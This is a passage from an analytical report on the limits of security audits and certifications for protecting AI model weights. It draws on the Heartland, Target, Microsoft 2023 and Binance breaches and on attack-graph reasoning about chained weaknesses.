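If an attacker takes over two engineers' accounts, writes a change that sends the weights to an outside server, and approves it from both accounts, the log shows one change with two approvals. It shows the same if an insider hides a subtle flaw in his code and two honest reviewers miss it. In both cases the auditor would correctly count the change as properly approved, because the rule operated as designed. Whether the rule stops such an attacker depends largely on things such as how well the reviewers read code and how hard it is to take over two accounts. The SL2 list makes account theft harder by requiring a hardware security key for sensitive interactions, but an auditor who checks each control separately may never consider the key requirement and the approval rule together.

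A control can also fail its purpose simply because the equipment is poor. In *Compliant, Yet Breached* (Chandola, 2017), a security consultant describes a company that had to protect its payment terminals with locks and cameras to meet the card industry's standard. It installed both and qualified for certification. But the locks were easy to open and the cameras recorded nothing in the dark, so someone tampered with the terminals and the company lost data. The finance department had turned down a request for better equipment. A more thorough auditor would have caught these faults by trying a lock and watching a night's footage, but even the most thorough check of the approval log would not expose the attacker with two stolen accounts.

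### What 25 clean samples show

Auditors often check a sample of events instead of all of them. Suppose a developer made 2,000 changes to sensitive code in a year. The auditor picks 25 at random and finds that every one had two approvals.

Let *p* be the share of all changes that lacked proper approval. The chance that all 25 sampled changes were properly approved is then about (1 − *p*)^25. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11 per cent. A clean sample therefore lets the auditor rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, failure rates above about 11 per cent, but not lower ones. Among 2,000 changes, about 220 could still have lacked proper approval.

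Larger samples lower the limit slowly. The auditor would need about 60 clean samples to bring it down to 5 per cent and nearly 300 to bring it to 1 per cent.

This method suits errors that happen by chance. If tired engineers occasionally forget a second approval, the rate of forgetting matters, and a random sample estimates it fairly. An attacker chooses when to skip approval and may need only one unapproved change. If there was exactly one among the 2,000, a sample of 25 had a 1 in 80 chance of including it. An attacker who knows that engineers skip the rule during outages can wait for an outage or cause one.

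The calculation also assumes that the auditor picks from a complete list. If the list comes from the approval tool, it won't include changes that someone made by editing the files directly, and the auditor could check all 2,000 entries without finding them. The auditor can avoid this by starting from the running software and asking for the approval behind each difference from the previous version.

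Software can do much of this work. NIST (2016) describes automated assessments that compare the desired state of a system with its actual state. A program could compare every recorded change with its approvals, which would remove the sampling error, but it would still accept the change that came from two stolen accounts.

### What the audit leaves out

A SOC 2 examination generally covers a particular system that provides a service, not the whole company. RAND considered five environments in which a developer has to protect its weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations run by another organisation. If an audit covered only the public service, its report could be accurate while the same weights remained open to theft from a research cluster that the auditor did not examine.

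Suppliers can fall outside the audit too. The appendix to Blanco-Best's statement explains that when a supplier's services form part of the system, the company's managers may choose whether the system description covers the supplier's controls (the "inclusive" method) or leaves them out (the "carve-out" method). A developer that rents its computers from a cloud provider could therefore carve out the guards and locks at the building that holds the weights. This can be reasonable if the provider has a good report of its own, but somebody has to read that report and check it against the developer's. The SL3 list is stricter, since it requires any supplier who could access sensitive material to have security commensurate with the developer's.

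Another AICPA examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, suits the question about weights better. It generally covers a whole organisation, and managers remain responsible for every control in their security programme, including those a supplier performs. But the company can narrow the scope to one system or business unit, so a reader has to check it here as well.

Forgotten copies of the weights are harder to audit, because a developer can't include a system in the audit if it doesn't know about it. If a developer relies on regular searches for stray copies, an auditor can ask which machines the searches covered. The auditor would learn more by planting a harmless dummy file on a research server and checking whether the next search finds it.

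Organizations sometimes expose large amounts of data by accident. For example, RAND cites a 2023 press report that Microsoft's AI researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, many times the size of a one-terabyte model.

### Drift between audits

Systems change after an audit. An engineer might keep extra permissions granted to fix an urgent problem, or a new server might go into service with its default settings. Each change may be small, but together they can leave a developer with weaker security than its last audit report describes.

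A Type 2 report covers more than a single day, but the period can still be short. The report that QuesTek (2025), an American engineering company, makes available for one of its software services covers the three months from 27 November 2023 to 26 February 2024, and the opinion doesn't extend to later months. An OC3 operation can last several months, so an attacker could begin and finish one between two such periods.

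RAND's SL3 list addresses part of this problem by having the developer keep a protected reference copy, or "gold image", of all software that matters to the security of the weights, and frequently compare the software in use against it. A mismatch may mean that an intruder has altered something. It may also be an innocent mistake, which RAND still considers critical to correct because such mistakes degrade security. The comparison would also expose a change that somebody made outside the approval tool, unless that person could also alter the reference copy.

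Frequent automatic comparisons with a reference copy can reduce how long a fault goes unnoticed from months to days or less. But they catch only departures from that copy, so they won't flag an unsafe setting that the copy itself contains.

Other controls consist of periodic reviews, and an auditor can easily mistake a completed review for proof that the risks it found were fixed. Chandola cites the card industry's requirement that companies review their firewall rules every six months, and advises companies to also require staff to deal with the risks the review uncovers. Otherwise, a company could hold its review on time, file a list of dangerous rules, and leave them all in force.

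### Auditors paid by the audited, and the Delve case

The discussion so far assumes a competent auditor who does the work. In a SOC 2 examination, the company under audit normally chooses and pays the auditor. ComplianceHub, a website on compliance, notes that those who buy the reports don't always bear the risk if the reports are wrong. A start-up may want a report mainly because a large customer has asked for one, and then a quick, cheap report serves its purpose as well as a careful one. The mismatch between who pays for the report and who bears the risk is greater with model weights, because a theft could also harm people who are not customers.

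Commercial pressure pushes in the same direction. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, SOC 2 audits were originally slow and expensive because auditors had to go through the controls in detail, and newer software companies promise to compress months of work into days. ComplianceHub reports that one of these companies, Vanta, sells an express package for about $5,000. That pays for very few hours of an experienced auditor's time, though a low price doesn't prove that the work is bad, since software can collect settings and logs far more cheaply than people can.

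The most serious recent allegations concern Delve, a start-up that sold software for getting through such audits. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* puts its valuation at $300 million. An anonymous accuser, writing as DeepDelver, made the allegations in *Delve*, a post about the company. DeepDelver's employer was one of a few hundred clients that received an email saying that Delve had exposed their audit reports in a publicly accessible spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent.

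According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), DeepDelver's main allegations are that Delve's platform generated audit conclusions before the observation periods had ended, and that reports marked controls as effective despite missing evidence for access reviews, logging or incident response tests. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* adds that 493 of the 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typo. It also reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and that a class action followed.

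Delve denies the accusations. IANS Research reports that the company says it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance.

Templates could explain why hundreds of reports share their wording, and even a typing error. They wouldn't explain the most damaging allegation, that a report gave a conclusion about a period that hadn't finished. If this is true, customers who relied on the reports could not be sure that the controls existed, let alone worked. Delve's point about responsibility is fair, but it doesn't establish whether the auditors who signed the opinions tested anything.

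The AICPA's concerns extend beyond one company. In the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, Carl Mayes, the institute's vice president for ethics and firm quality, said that some accounting firms rely too heavily on outside SOC platforms without applying the professional judgement that the standards require. The institute has been monitoring firms that perform SOC 2 audits, including those that produce them in large numbers. CertPro, a compliance company, reported that the AICPA planned to expand its oversight of peer reviews from 1 June 2026. In these reviews, accountants check the work of other firms. "Some firms" could mean a handful or hundreds, so readers can't judge from these statements how far to discount a typical report, but they have reason to check who signed it and whether the tests it lists fit the company.

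Someone other than the developer could choose the auditor. Ross and Pillitteri provide for government-sponsored assessments as well as self-assessments and independent ones. If a government chose the auditor, the developer could not shop for a lenient one, but the auditor would still face the same problems of scope, sampling and drift.

### What audits do well

Audits are good at finding controls that are missing or have weakened over time. An auditor who finds that one engineer alone can change the code protecting the weights needs no statistics to show a weakness, and the developer can usually act on the finding at once. Ross and Pillitteri likewise say their procedures can be used to identify weaknesses, confirm that the organisation has fixed them, and support continuous monitoring.

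A comprehensive list also makes a company look at things it would rather ignore. Chandola describes a defence-related company that had bought the latest firewalls and saw no need to follow any security standard. It lost data to malware that came in through an outside firm, which had access so it could maintain the temperature in the server rooms. Chandola argues that any effort to meet a recognised standard would have uncovered the gap, since the standards cover suppliers as well as networks. RAND addresses the same sort of weakness when it says that SL3 extends to the whole supply chain, down to the air conditioners.

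The cost is modest for a leading AI developer. In 2017 Chandola put the audit services for a typical compliance certification at a few hundred thousand dollars, with up to a few million more for the changes needed to qualify. The audit services would cost less than 1 per cent of the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4. A developer can also share some of the expense with other buyers, because specialist laboratories assess widely used security products. Ross and Pillitteri note that these laboratories can afford to examine a product in greater depth than a single customer could, since it may go into hundreds of thousands of systems.

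Audits are also easy to repeat. Once an auditor has worked out how to compare every code change with its approvals, a program can run the comparison each night. The auditor can then spend the next visit on what the program can't do, such as asking an engineer how he would get a change through if no colleague were available to approve it.

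## Breaches of organisations that had passed security audits

Companies that handle payment cards have to meet a detailed security standard, and several have had millions of card numbers stolen soon after an assessor found them compliant. Indictments, lawsuits and congressional inquiries have made public details of these breaches that companies usually keep private, so the cases can help an auditor judge how much to trust a clean report.

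The standard is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. An industry council founded by five card networks, including Visa and MasterCard, manages it. Like RAND's lists, it is fairly prescriptive. It has 12 requirements grouped under six goals. Independent firms approved by the card networks audit the larger companies.

A theft from a company that has passed can have three explanations:

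- The company's controls were not working at the time.
- The attack went through something the assessor did not examine.
- The company met the standard, but the standard did not ask for enough.

Each needs a different remedy. An auditor using RAND's SL3 list could check unreliable controls more often and widen a scope that is too narrow, but auditing cannot add a measure that the list lacks.

### Heartland Payment Systems

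Heartland Payment Systems passed card payments between shops and banks. Its *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual report for 2008, describes its security. An outside assessor confirmed in April 2008 that Heartland complied with PCI DSS. Other auditors reported each year on whether its controls operated effectively, and another firm regularly tested its systems for ways to break in. Heartland also encrypted the card numbers in its databases.

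When the assessor gave that confirmation, intruders were already inside the company. The indictment in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Albert Gonzalez* (2009) dates the break-in to about 26 December 2007. It accuses two unnamed hackers in or near Russia of using SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web page that expects ordinary text. The insurers who later sued Heartland's assessor date the first injection to 24 July 2007, according to Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach*.

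According to the complaint summarised in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *In re Heartland Payment Systems, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2009), the intruders first entered through a payroll application, which held internal company information but no card accounts. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010), an account of a workshop with Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, traces the flaw to code written eight years earlier for a web form. Neither annual audits nor continuous monitoring had found the flaw.

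The intruders then spent almost six months working their way from the corporate network to the separate network that processed payments, while hiding from several antivirus products. There they installed a "sniffer", a program that records data as it passes through a network. According to the indictment, they stole more than 130 million card numbers.

The sniffer worked because the card numbers were readable as they moved through Heartland's systems. Carr (2009), in *Statement of Robert Carr*, told a Senate committee that the industry's rules did not require companies to encrypt card data in transit. Heartland could therefore follow the standard on this point and still leave the numbers readable to thieves. RAND's lists are similar in that confidential computing, which protects data while a processor works on it, appears only at SL4. A developer at SL3 could encrypt every stored copy of its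 weights and still expose them in the memory of the machines that run the model.

But the gap in the standard doesn't explain how the intruders stayed in the company's networks for so long. Visa investigated and concluded that Heartland had broken its rules. It removed Heartland from its public list of compliant service providers and planned to put it on probation for two years after its next certification. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trustwave Sued by Insurers Following Heartland Breach* reports that Visa found eight violations of PCI DSS. One was that Heartland didn't monitor network access, according to iTnews' *Trustwave sued for $40m over Heartland PCI-DSS checks*. Such monitoring might well have exposed intruders who were moving between networks for months.

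Carr disagreed. *Heartland breach shows why compliance is not enough* (Vijayan, 2010) reports his claim that Heartland had implemented every control the standard required. Carr had an interest in defending Heartland, but Visa also had an interest in blaming Heartland rather than a standard that Visa had helped to create. In *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014), a Star Tribune investigation, Carr later said that the assessors' report was full of "glaring errors" and that they had overlooked one of Heartland's data centres. If so, their report could not show that every control was in place.

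The evidence supports parts of all three explanations. The standard allowed the stolen data to be left readable, and Visa's findings, if correct, mean that Heartland lacked required controls. It is less clear whether the audits were too narrow. One of Carr's lessons from the breach was to give auditors a wide scope, because the thieves had reached the payment network from another network, but Heartland's audits may have covered the web form and missed the flaw. Heartland is therefore not a clear example of a company that met every requirement and was still robbed, although Carr presented it as one.

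### Target

The 2013 breach of Target, a large American retailer, is better documented between the first intrusion and the theft. The main public account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). A kill chain is the series of steps an attacker has to complete, from researching the victim to taking the data. The defender can stop the attack by blocking any one step. The Senate account relies on press reports and expert analyses published before Target had finished its own investigation, so some steps remain uncertain.

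The thieves began with Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania. Fazio had remote access to Target's network for billing, submitting contracts and managing projects. Someone sent Fazio emails carrying malicious software and stole its login details. According to investigators, Fazio was using a free antivirus product meant for home users that did not scan in real time.

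The main events followed quickly:

- **September 2013:** An assessor finds that Target complies with PCI DSS.
- **12 November:** The attackers enter Target's network.
- **15 to 28 November:** They try out their software on a small number of tills.
- **30 November:** They have infected most of the tills, and they install more software to carry the stolen data out. Target's detection system raises urgent alarms.
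- **2 December:** Card data begins to leave the network.
- **12 December:** The Justice Department tells Target about the theft.
- **15 December:** Target removes most of the malicious software.

Attackers reportedly stole Fazio's login details at least two months before the breach. As at Heartland, they may therefore already have had a way in when the assessor finished. They took about 40 million card numbers, plus names, addresses and other personal details of up to 70 million customers.

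An assessor of the card systems would have had little reason to look at Fazio. In its annual report, Target said the assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" to be compliant. PCI DSS required a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, for remote access to payment networks. But Fazio probably used a billing system that was not technically part of a payment network, and a former manager said Target rarely asked its minor contractors for a second step. So Target could let Fazio log in without one and still comply with that rule.

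Nobody has publicly established how the attackers got from the billing system to the tills. A former member of Target's security team thought the portal was probably not fully isolated from the rest of the network. Outside analysts suggested that the attackers had used a default account in management software. PCI DSS required companies to change or remove such accounts, so if the analysts were right, Target had violated the standard, and the standard's limited scope was not the only problem.

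The alarms are the strongest evidence about the controls. A detection product from the security company FireEye issued an urgent alert each time the attackers installed or updated the software they used to take data out. Another product had detected suspicious activity on the same server around 28 November. Target's security team did not react, and it had not allowed the FireEye product to delete such software automatically. The attackers took no card data out until 2 December, about two days after the first FireEye alert, so a quick response could have prevented the loss.

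The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee suggests that staff who often saw such alerts might have taken it for a false alarm and therefore not acted on it. An auditor checking whether Target had a working detection system would have found that it did, in the sense that it detected the attack. The weakness was in how staff responded, which an auditor can check only by looking at how they handled past alerts or by setting one off.

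The thieves most likely got in through something outside the assessment and succeeded because Target did not act on its own alarms. The stricter standard that Heartland's case seems to call for might not have helped Target much. Bob Russo, then general manager of the PCI council, made the point that "it's up to you to actually lock the door," as eWEEK reported.

### "Never compliant when breached"

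The card industry responded that the breached companies had not been compliant. Russo said that up to then he had "not seen a breach where the merchant was compliant", according to Electronic Payments International's *The largest identity theft incident in US*. Eduardo Perez, Visa's head of global data security, said in American Banker's *Making PCI Grade, Missing Big Picture* (2009) that every company that had lost card data had turned out to be materially out of compliance at the time. He accepted that a compliant company could in principle suffer a breach, and he distinguished validation, which describes a company at one moment, from compliance that lasts.

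Some evidence supports that distinction. Vijayan (2015) reported that the telecommunications company Verizon found fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after validation. Verizon also found that the breached companies were not compliant. The industry's claim may well be true, at least in the sense that investigators looked for violations and found them.

Carr thought the claim was true because of a flaw in the rules. In the American Banker interview, he objected to rules that require companies to protect the data in their systems and track all access to their networks. Under such rules, he said, "anyone who is breached, by definition, is in violation". If data is stolen, the theft itself shows that the company didn't protect it.

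His objection applies to some rules better than others. An investigator can check whether a company changed its default passwords without knowing whether it was breached. But if a rule requires "adequate" protection, the investigator may conclude from the breach itself that the protection was inadequate.

Even when every rule is precise, investigators who search hard enough will usually find a violation. Suppose a standard has 200 requirements and a careful company meets each one 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all 200 on a given day is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. An investigator with perfect information would therefore find at least one violation at about 87 per cent of such companies, including those that nobody has ever attacked. An annual assessor who works from samples would miss many of these violations and pass the company.

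The industry's claim therefore depends on how common violations are at companies that were not breached. Suppose investigators examine ten breached companies and find all ten in violation. If two-thirds of all companies are in violation at any time, and violations have nothing to do with breaches, the chance of this result is (2/3)^10, or about 2 per cent, so the result would be good evidence that violations matter. But if a thorough investigation would find violations at 90 per cent of all companies, the chance is about 35 per cent, and the result is very weak evidence.

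The industry could test the claim properly by having the same investigators examine breached and unbreached companies equally thoroughly, without knowing which were which. It could also ask whether the missing control would have stopped the attack. At Heartland, "materially out of compliance" might refer to missing network monitoring, which is a plausible cause of the loss, or to an out-of-date document, which would not be.

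Analysts and investigators also had reason to interpret the same finding differently. The security research firm Securosis argued that the certification process has broken down if assessors certify companies that investigators later find non-compliant. The industry's reply defends the standard but weakens the case for relying on the certificate, because a customer can't tell whether the company has since fallen out of compliance and won't find out until after a theft.

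Trustwave, a security company in Chicago, assessed both Heartland and Target. According to MSSP Alert's *Trustwave Says Security Breach Lawsuit Is Without Merit*, when Heartland's insurers sought to recover $30 million from Trustwave, the company replied that its contract made clear that an assessment was no guarantee. That is a reasonable description of what an assessor can promise, and it limits how far anyone else should rely on the result.

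Target said in government filings that it expected to be found non-compliant despite its clean audit report from September, because companies almost always are after a breach.

A similar dispute could follow the theft of model weights from a developer that had passed an SL3 audit. The SL3 list calls for "effective honeypots", for example, and after a theft anyone could say that the honeypots had not been effective. The auditor can reduce this problem by writing down in advance what evidence would count as meeting each item. But RAND defines an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart" OC3 operations, so one successful theft would not prove that the system fell short of SL3. Only a record of many attempts could show whether the theft was due to bad luck or weak security.

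### Comparing companies with and without certificates

Heartland and Target are well known because their controls failed. Senate reports aren't written about retailers whose controls stopped an attack, so a collection of breaches cannot show that controls are useless, or even that certified companies are breached as often as others.

The Star Tribune investigation found that, besides Target, Trustwave had given clean reviews to at least six companies that later suffered breaches. A former assessor said he had done about one assessment a week, and that bonuses rewarded speed. These are good reasons to ask questions about Trustwave's work. But Trustwave was also the largest firm in the business and had carried out thousands of audits, most of which were followed by no known problem. Even if its audits were of average quality, the firm with the most clients would tend to have the most clients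 with breaches.

A fair comparison needs the number of companies that each firm passed, how many of those later had breaches, and the same figures for companies that had not passed. Visa and MasterCard kept the lists of merchants and their assessors secret, so the journalists could check only a separate public list of companies that process or store data for merchants.

Even complete lists would not settle whether certification works, because companies that seek certificates differ from those that don't. Suppose that careful companies have a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year and careless ones a 10 per cent chance, and that the certificate itself changes nothing. If 80 per cent of certified companies are careful, but only 20 per cent of the others, the yearly breach rates are:

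- certified: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 per cent;
- uncertified: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4 per cent.

The certified companies would have fewer than half as many breaches, even though the certificate did nothing to prevent them. An insurer could still use the certificate to identify careful companies and set prices. But if a regulator made it compulsory, careless companies would obtain it and stay careless, so breaches would not fall.

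Other differences can have the opposite effect and make certified companies look worse. A company that has to monitor its network may discover breaches that a less watchful company would miss. Large companies are more attractive to thieves and may also be more likely to hold certificates. Insurance claims avoid some of the problems of press reports, because companies have a financial reason to file them, but they leave out uninsured companies and undetected thefts.

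Comparisons of individual controls have the same weakness. A company that limits its administrators' powers probably does many other things well, and in a simple comparison their combined effect would appear to come from that one control. Companies' questionnaire answers about their own controls may also be wrong. Mitch and colleagues report that the US Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own security, and that audits of a sample in 2019 found some lacked basic measures such as a second login step. The department now requires many contractors to undergo outside assessments.

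Researchers can make better comparisons when rules change. They could compare breaches at defence contractors before and after outside assessments became compulsory, using contractors whose requirements had not changed to account for general trends. They could also compare organisations just above and just below a rule's threshold. For example, a former US programme for chemical plants covered only sites that held certain quantities of dangerous chemicals. Sites just above and just below those quantities should otherwise be similar, so a difference in their security would more plausibly come from the rule.

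In a RAND study, Mitch and colleagues compared seven regimes, including PCI DSS, but found too little public data on the security performance of the organisations involved to show which approaches give the most robust security. They did find that organisations are less likely to meet requirements fully without independent checks. For instance, when the US health department began proactively auditing health care organisations, it found widespread non-compliance that their self-assessments had not prevented.

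That finding supports using independent auditors, but it concerns whether organisations follow the rules and doesn't show how many thefts the rules prevent. Mitch and colleagues also rate their four options for AI on the "level of security achieved", from high for government-enforced standards to low for self-regulation. These ratings are plausible, since a regulator with legal powers can demand more, but data is scarce and nobody has measured the difference, so they are best read as reasoned expectations.

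According to the same RAND study, independent researchers found that some of the scanning tools used for PCI DSS did not consistently detect known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. If a study found little difference between certified and uncertified companies, the cause might be poor scanners, even if the requirements were sound.

### From card numbers to model weights

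The criminals who stole from Heartland and Target ran operations that were modest by RAND's standards. The Heartland indictment describes four people, who rented servers in several countries and tested their software against about 20 antivirus programs. The group was closer in size to OC2's single professional than to OC3's ten, although it worked for many months. The software on Target's tills was a tailored version of a product that sold on criminal forums for about $2,000. A director at the security company McAfee called Target's version "absolutely unsophisticated", while a Homeland Security official called it "incredibly sophisticated".

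A more capable attacker, such as a state, can exploit the same failures. It can steal a contractor's password, enter through a payroll application or continue its attack when nobody answers an alarm. If a developer's controls would fail against the Heartland group, they are unlikely to work against an intelligence service.

A control's success against criminals does not carry over to states in the same way. If a study showed that a control halved insurance claims, most of those claims would concern criminals looking for money. The Heartland group looked for victims in a list of the 500 largest American companies and could move on when one proved difficult. A control can protect a company from such thieves by making it harder to rob than other companies. A state that wants the weights of a particular model has few substitutes and may keep trying. States have broken into well-defended companies,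 as in the 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service, but RAND's experts believed that most such operations never become public, so breach statistics would leave many of them out.

Card theft is also easier to discover than weight theft. Thieves have to sell or use the cards, and a bank that sees the fraud can trace it to a shop. Target learned of its breach from the Justice Department. A government that steals weights can run them on its own machines without selling anything, and the developer might never find out. So a low number of known thefts would be weaker evidence of good security for weights than for cards.

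Target's attackers took 11 gigabytes over two weeks, whereas the weights of a leading model can take up terabytes. Stealing even a one-terabyte model would mean moving roughly 90 times as much data, so a developer that watches outgoing traffic would have a better chance of noticing. Target's attackers sent their data out during busy shopping hours, presumably to hide it, and someone stealing weights would also try to disguise the transfer.

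A security failure does much more harm when it exposes model weights than when it exposes payment cards, because stolen weights cannot be cancelled. Banks cancel stolen cards so routinely that one seller of the Target cards offered refunds for any that were cancelled immediately. The card industry can accept the losses from some thefts each year, so a control that prevents nine thefts out of ten might be good enough for a retailer but not for an AI developer.

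Neither case provides much evidence about insiders, who make up half of what SL3 is supposed to stop, but Heartland did discover something relevant by accident. After the breach, it ran a program that searched its computers for misplaced data, which PCI DSS did not require, and found card numbers that employees had saved for their work. The thieves had not used these copies, and auditors had not found them in six annual audits.

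## Attacks that combine several weaknesses

The thieves who stole card numbers from Target needed a contractor's password, a way from a billing system to the tills, and an alarm that nobody answered. None of these alone would have been enough. Security specialists call such a sequence an attack chain. Each step uses a different weakness and gives the attacker something the next step requires, such as a login, control of a machine or the name of the right employee.

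Attacks that combine several weaknesses are hard to assess with a checklist, because how serious each weakness is depends on what else the attacker has. A staff directory that every employee can read does little harm until an outsider controls one employee's laptop. An auditor who inspects the directory and the laptop separately could find nothing seriously wrong with either.

RAND acknowledges that its scores for single attack vectors do not capture "the ability to creatively string these attack vectors together". Scoring every chain would have been impractical, because 38 vectors can form 38 × 37 × 36 = 50,616 ordered chains of three different vectors. Most of these chains make no sense, but even 1 per cent of them would have been far too many for 32 experts to score.

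### Attack graphs

Since the 1990s, computer security researchers have used attack graphs to study attacks that chain several weaknesses together. Each state in the graph describes what the attacker controls or knows at some point, and each step is an action that takes the attacker from one state to another. A path is a series of steps from the starting state to the target. The attacker needs only one complete path, so the defender has to block at least one step on every path.

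Suppose a fictional developer keeps its weights on a well-guarded server and makes an encrypted backup every night. One path through its attack graph has six states:

1. **Outside:** The attacker has no access.
2. **One laptop:** Someone in marketing opens a malicious attachment, and the attacker takes over the laptop.
3. **A name:** The attacker reads the staff directory and learns who maintains the backups.
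4. **The maintenance account:** Writing from the marketing employee's real account, the attacker tricks the maintainer into giving up his login.
5. **The backup settings:** The maintenance account can't read the weights, but it can edit the file that determines where the backups go and which key encrypts them.
6. **The weights:** That night the backup program, which is allowed to read the weights, encrypts them with the attacker's key and sends them to the attacker's server.

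An auditor could have checked everything on this path and correctly found that the directory contains no secrets, the maintenance account has no permission to read the weights, the backups are encrypted, and the settings file holds no passwords.

Two measures on RAND's lists could break the chain. SL2 requires a hardware security key for sensitive interactions, and SL3 requires two people to approve changes to configuration files that affect security. But both depend on somebody recognising that the account and the file are sensitive. The developer had classed them as routine because neither gives direct access to the weights.

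Attack graphs also help defenders choose between repairs. Suppose there is a second path, in which a visitor plugs a malicious device into the maintainer's computer and takes over his account directly. Better email filters would close the first path but not the second. A firewall rule that lets the backup machine connect only to the company's own storage would close both.

The method has two main limits. The first is the size of the graph. If 20 facts about a network can each be true or false, there are more than a million possible states, and with 30 facts there are more than a billion. Researchers often simplify the graph by assuming that attackers never lose access they have gained, which is usually close enough to the truth.

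The other limit is that a graph contains only the steps that a person or program knew to include. Zero-days are missing because, by definition, the defender doesn't know about them. Some researchers therefore count how many unknown flaws an attacker would need at the same time to reach the target. A system is less secure if an attacker needs one such flaw than if they need three, even if there is no known path to the weights in either case.

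### The arithmetic of routes and layers

The numbers in this part are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real AI developer.

RAND observes that attack vectors from separate categories can often act as independent paths to the weights. Suppose an attacker has nine such paths, each with a 5 per cent chance of success. The chance that all nine fail is 0.95^9, or about 63 per cent, so the attacker has about a 37 per cent chance of getting in by at least one. An auditor who assessed the paths separately might call each a small risk.

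If the developer closes one route completely, the attacker's chance of success falls only to 34 per cent, because the other eight remain open. One poorly defended route can also leave the developer exposed even when the other eight are well defended. If eight routes each have a 1 per cent chance of success and the ninth has a 30 per cent chance, the attacker's overall chance is about 35 per cent.

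These calculations assume that success on one route does not change the chance of success on another. The overall chance is 5 per cent if all nine routes succeed or fail together, and 45 per cent if no two can succeed in the same operation. An attacker may also be unable to try all nine, since a failed attempt can use up the budget or alert the defenders.

The arithmetic for layers of defence looks much more reassuring. If an attacker has to get through four layers, and each fails independently 10 per cent of the time, all four fail together in an average of one in 10,000 attempts (0.1^4).

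But suppose that 2 per cent of the time a single event, such as the theft of an administrator's account that controls every layer, defeats all four. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Even if each layer still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, the chance that all four fail is now slightly more than 2 per cent, about 200 times higher than before.

Adding layers barely helps when they share a weakness. Eight independent layers would all fail once in 100 million attempts, but eight layers with that weakness would still all fail about 2 per cent of the time. The developer would gain more by giving half of the layers a different administrator.

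An auditor can't use RAND's scores from 1 to 5 as the probabilities in these formulas, because the scores are rough expert opinions, not measured probabilities. Multiplying the scores along a chain would also count earlier attacks twice, because RAND told its experts to consider whether the attacker could perform any earlier attacks on which a step depends.

### Microsoft, 2023

In May and June 2023, intruders read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The main public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts under the US Department of Homeland Security. The review describes the intruders, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, as a group affiliated with China. They entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations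 and more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, Microsoft issues a token, a piece of data that proves to other Microsoft services who the user is. Microsoft signs the token with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens and log in without a password or a second login step. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016.

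Several controls should have prevented this, including the secure environment in which Microsoft kept its signing keys. The key got out anyway, and the Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and an attack using a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when it fails, which someone had moved to a less protected network. Microsoft later admitted that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the announcement until March 2024.

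Microsoft also checks some of the companies it buys for signs of intruders. In 2020 it bought Affirmed Networks, a telecommunications company, and it believes Storm-0558 had already compromised an engineer's device there. Microsoft didn't notice and gave the engineer a corporate login. In 2021 the group used this access to enter Microsoft's network and look through documents about how Microsoft manages identities. Microsoft thinks this intrusion probably led to the one in 2023, but it has no direct evidence that it did.

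The remaining failures are better established:

- **Retiring old keys:** Microsoft had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. It was still replacing keys of this type by hand, and it stopped doing so altogether that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert to tell staff that a key was too old.
- **Separating consumers from organisations:** The key should have worked only for personal accounts. But Microsoft had begun to publish the keys for both kinds of account in one place, at customers' request, without properly updating the software that told them apart. Its email service for organisations therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key.
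- **Spotting forgeries:** Microsoft had no system to detect tokens that its own software could not have produced. Google, by contrast, had redesigned its login system so that, as far as possible, it could check each credential against a record of those it had issued.

The old key alone would have let a thief open only personal accounts, and the software flaw was useless without the key. Together they gave access to essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. An auditor who found the key in 2022 would have had good reason to report it, but might have rated it a moderate problem because it wasn't supposed to open any government mailbox.

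The key theft was also a common-cause failure for Microsoft's customers. An auditor could have confirmed that each of the 22 organisations required strong passwords and a second login step. All of those controls relied on Microsoft's tokens, so one stolen key defeated them at all 22.

This is an imperfect example of controls that each pass inspection and then fail together. The Board called the intrusion preventable and found that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. A good audit could have found the ageing key and the missing alert, but probably not the software flaw, because nobody at Microsoft knew about it. The Board also saw a problem with official checks. It recommended that the government update FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, and set up special reviews of authorised services after serious incidents. RAND's SL4 list includes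 the controls from FedRAMP's strictest tier.

### Binance, 2026

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's report on the theft. The sequence of events is Binance's account of its own failure, and *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) points out that it is still subject to investigation and independent review.

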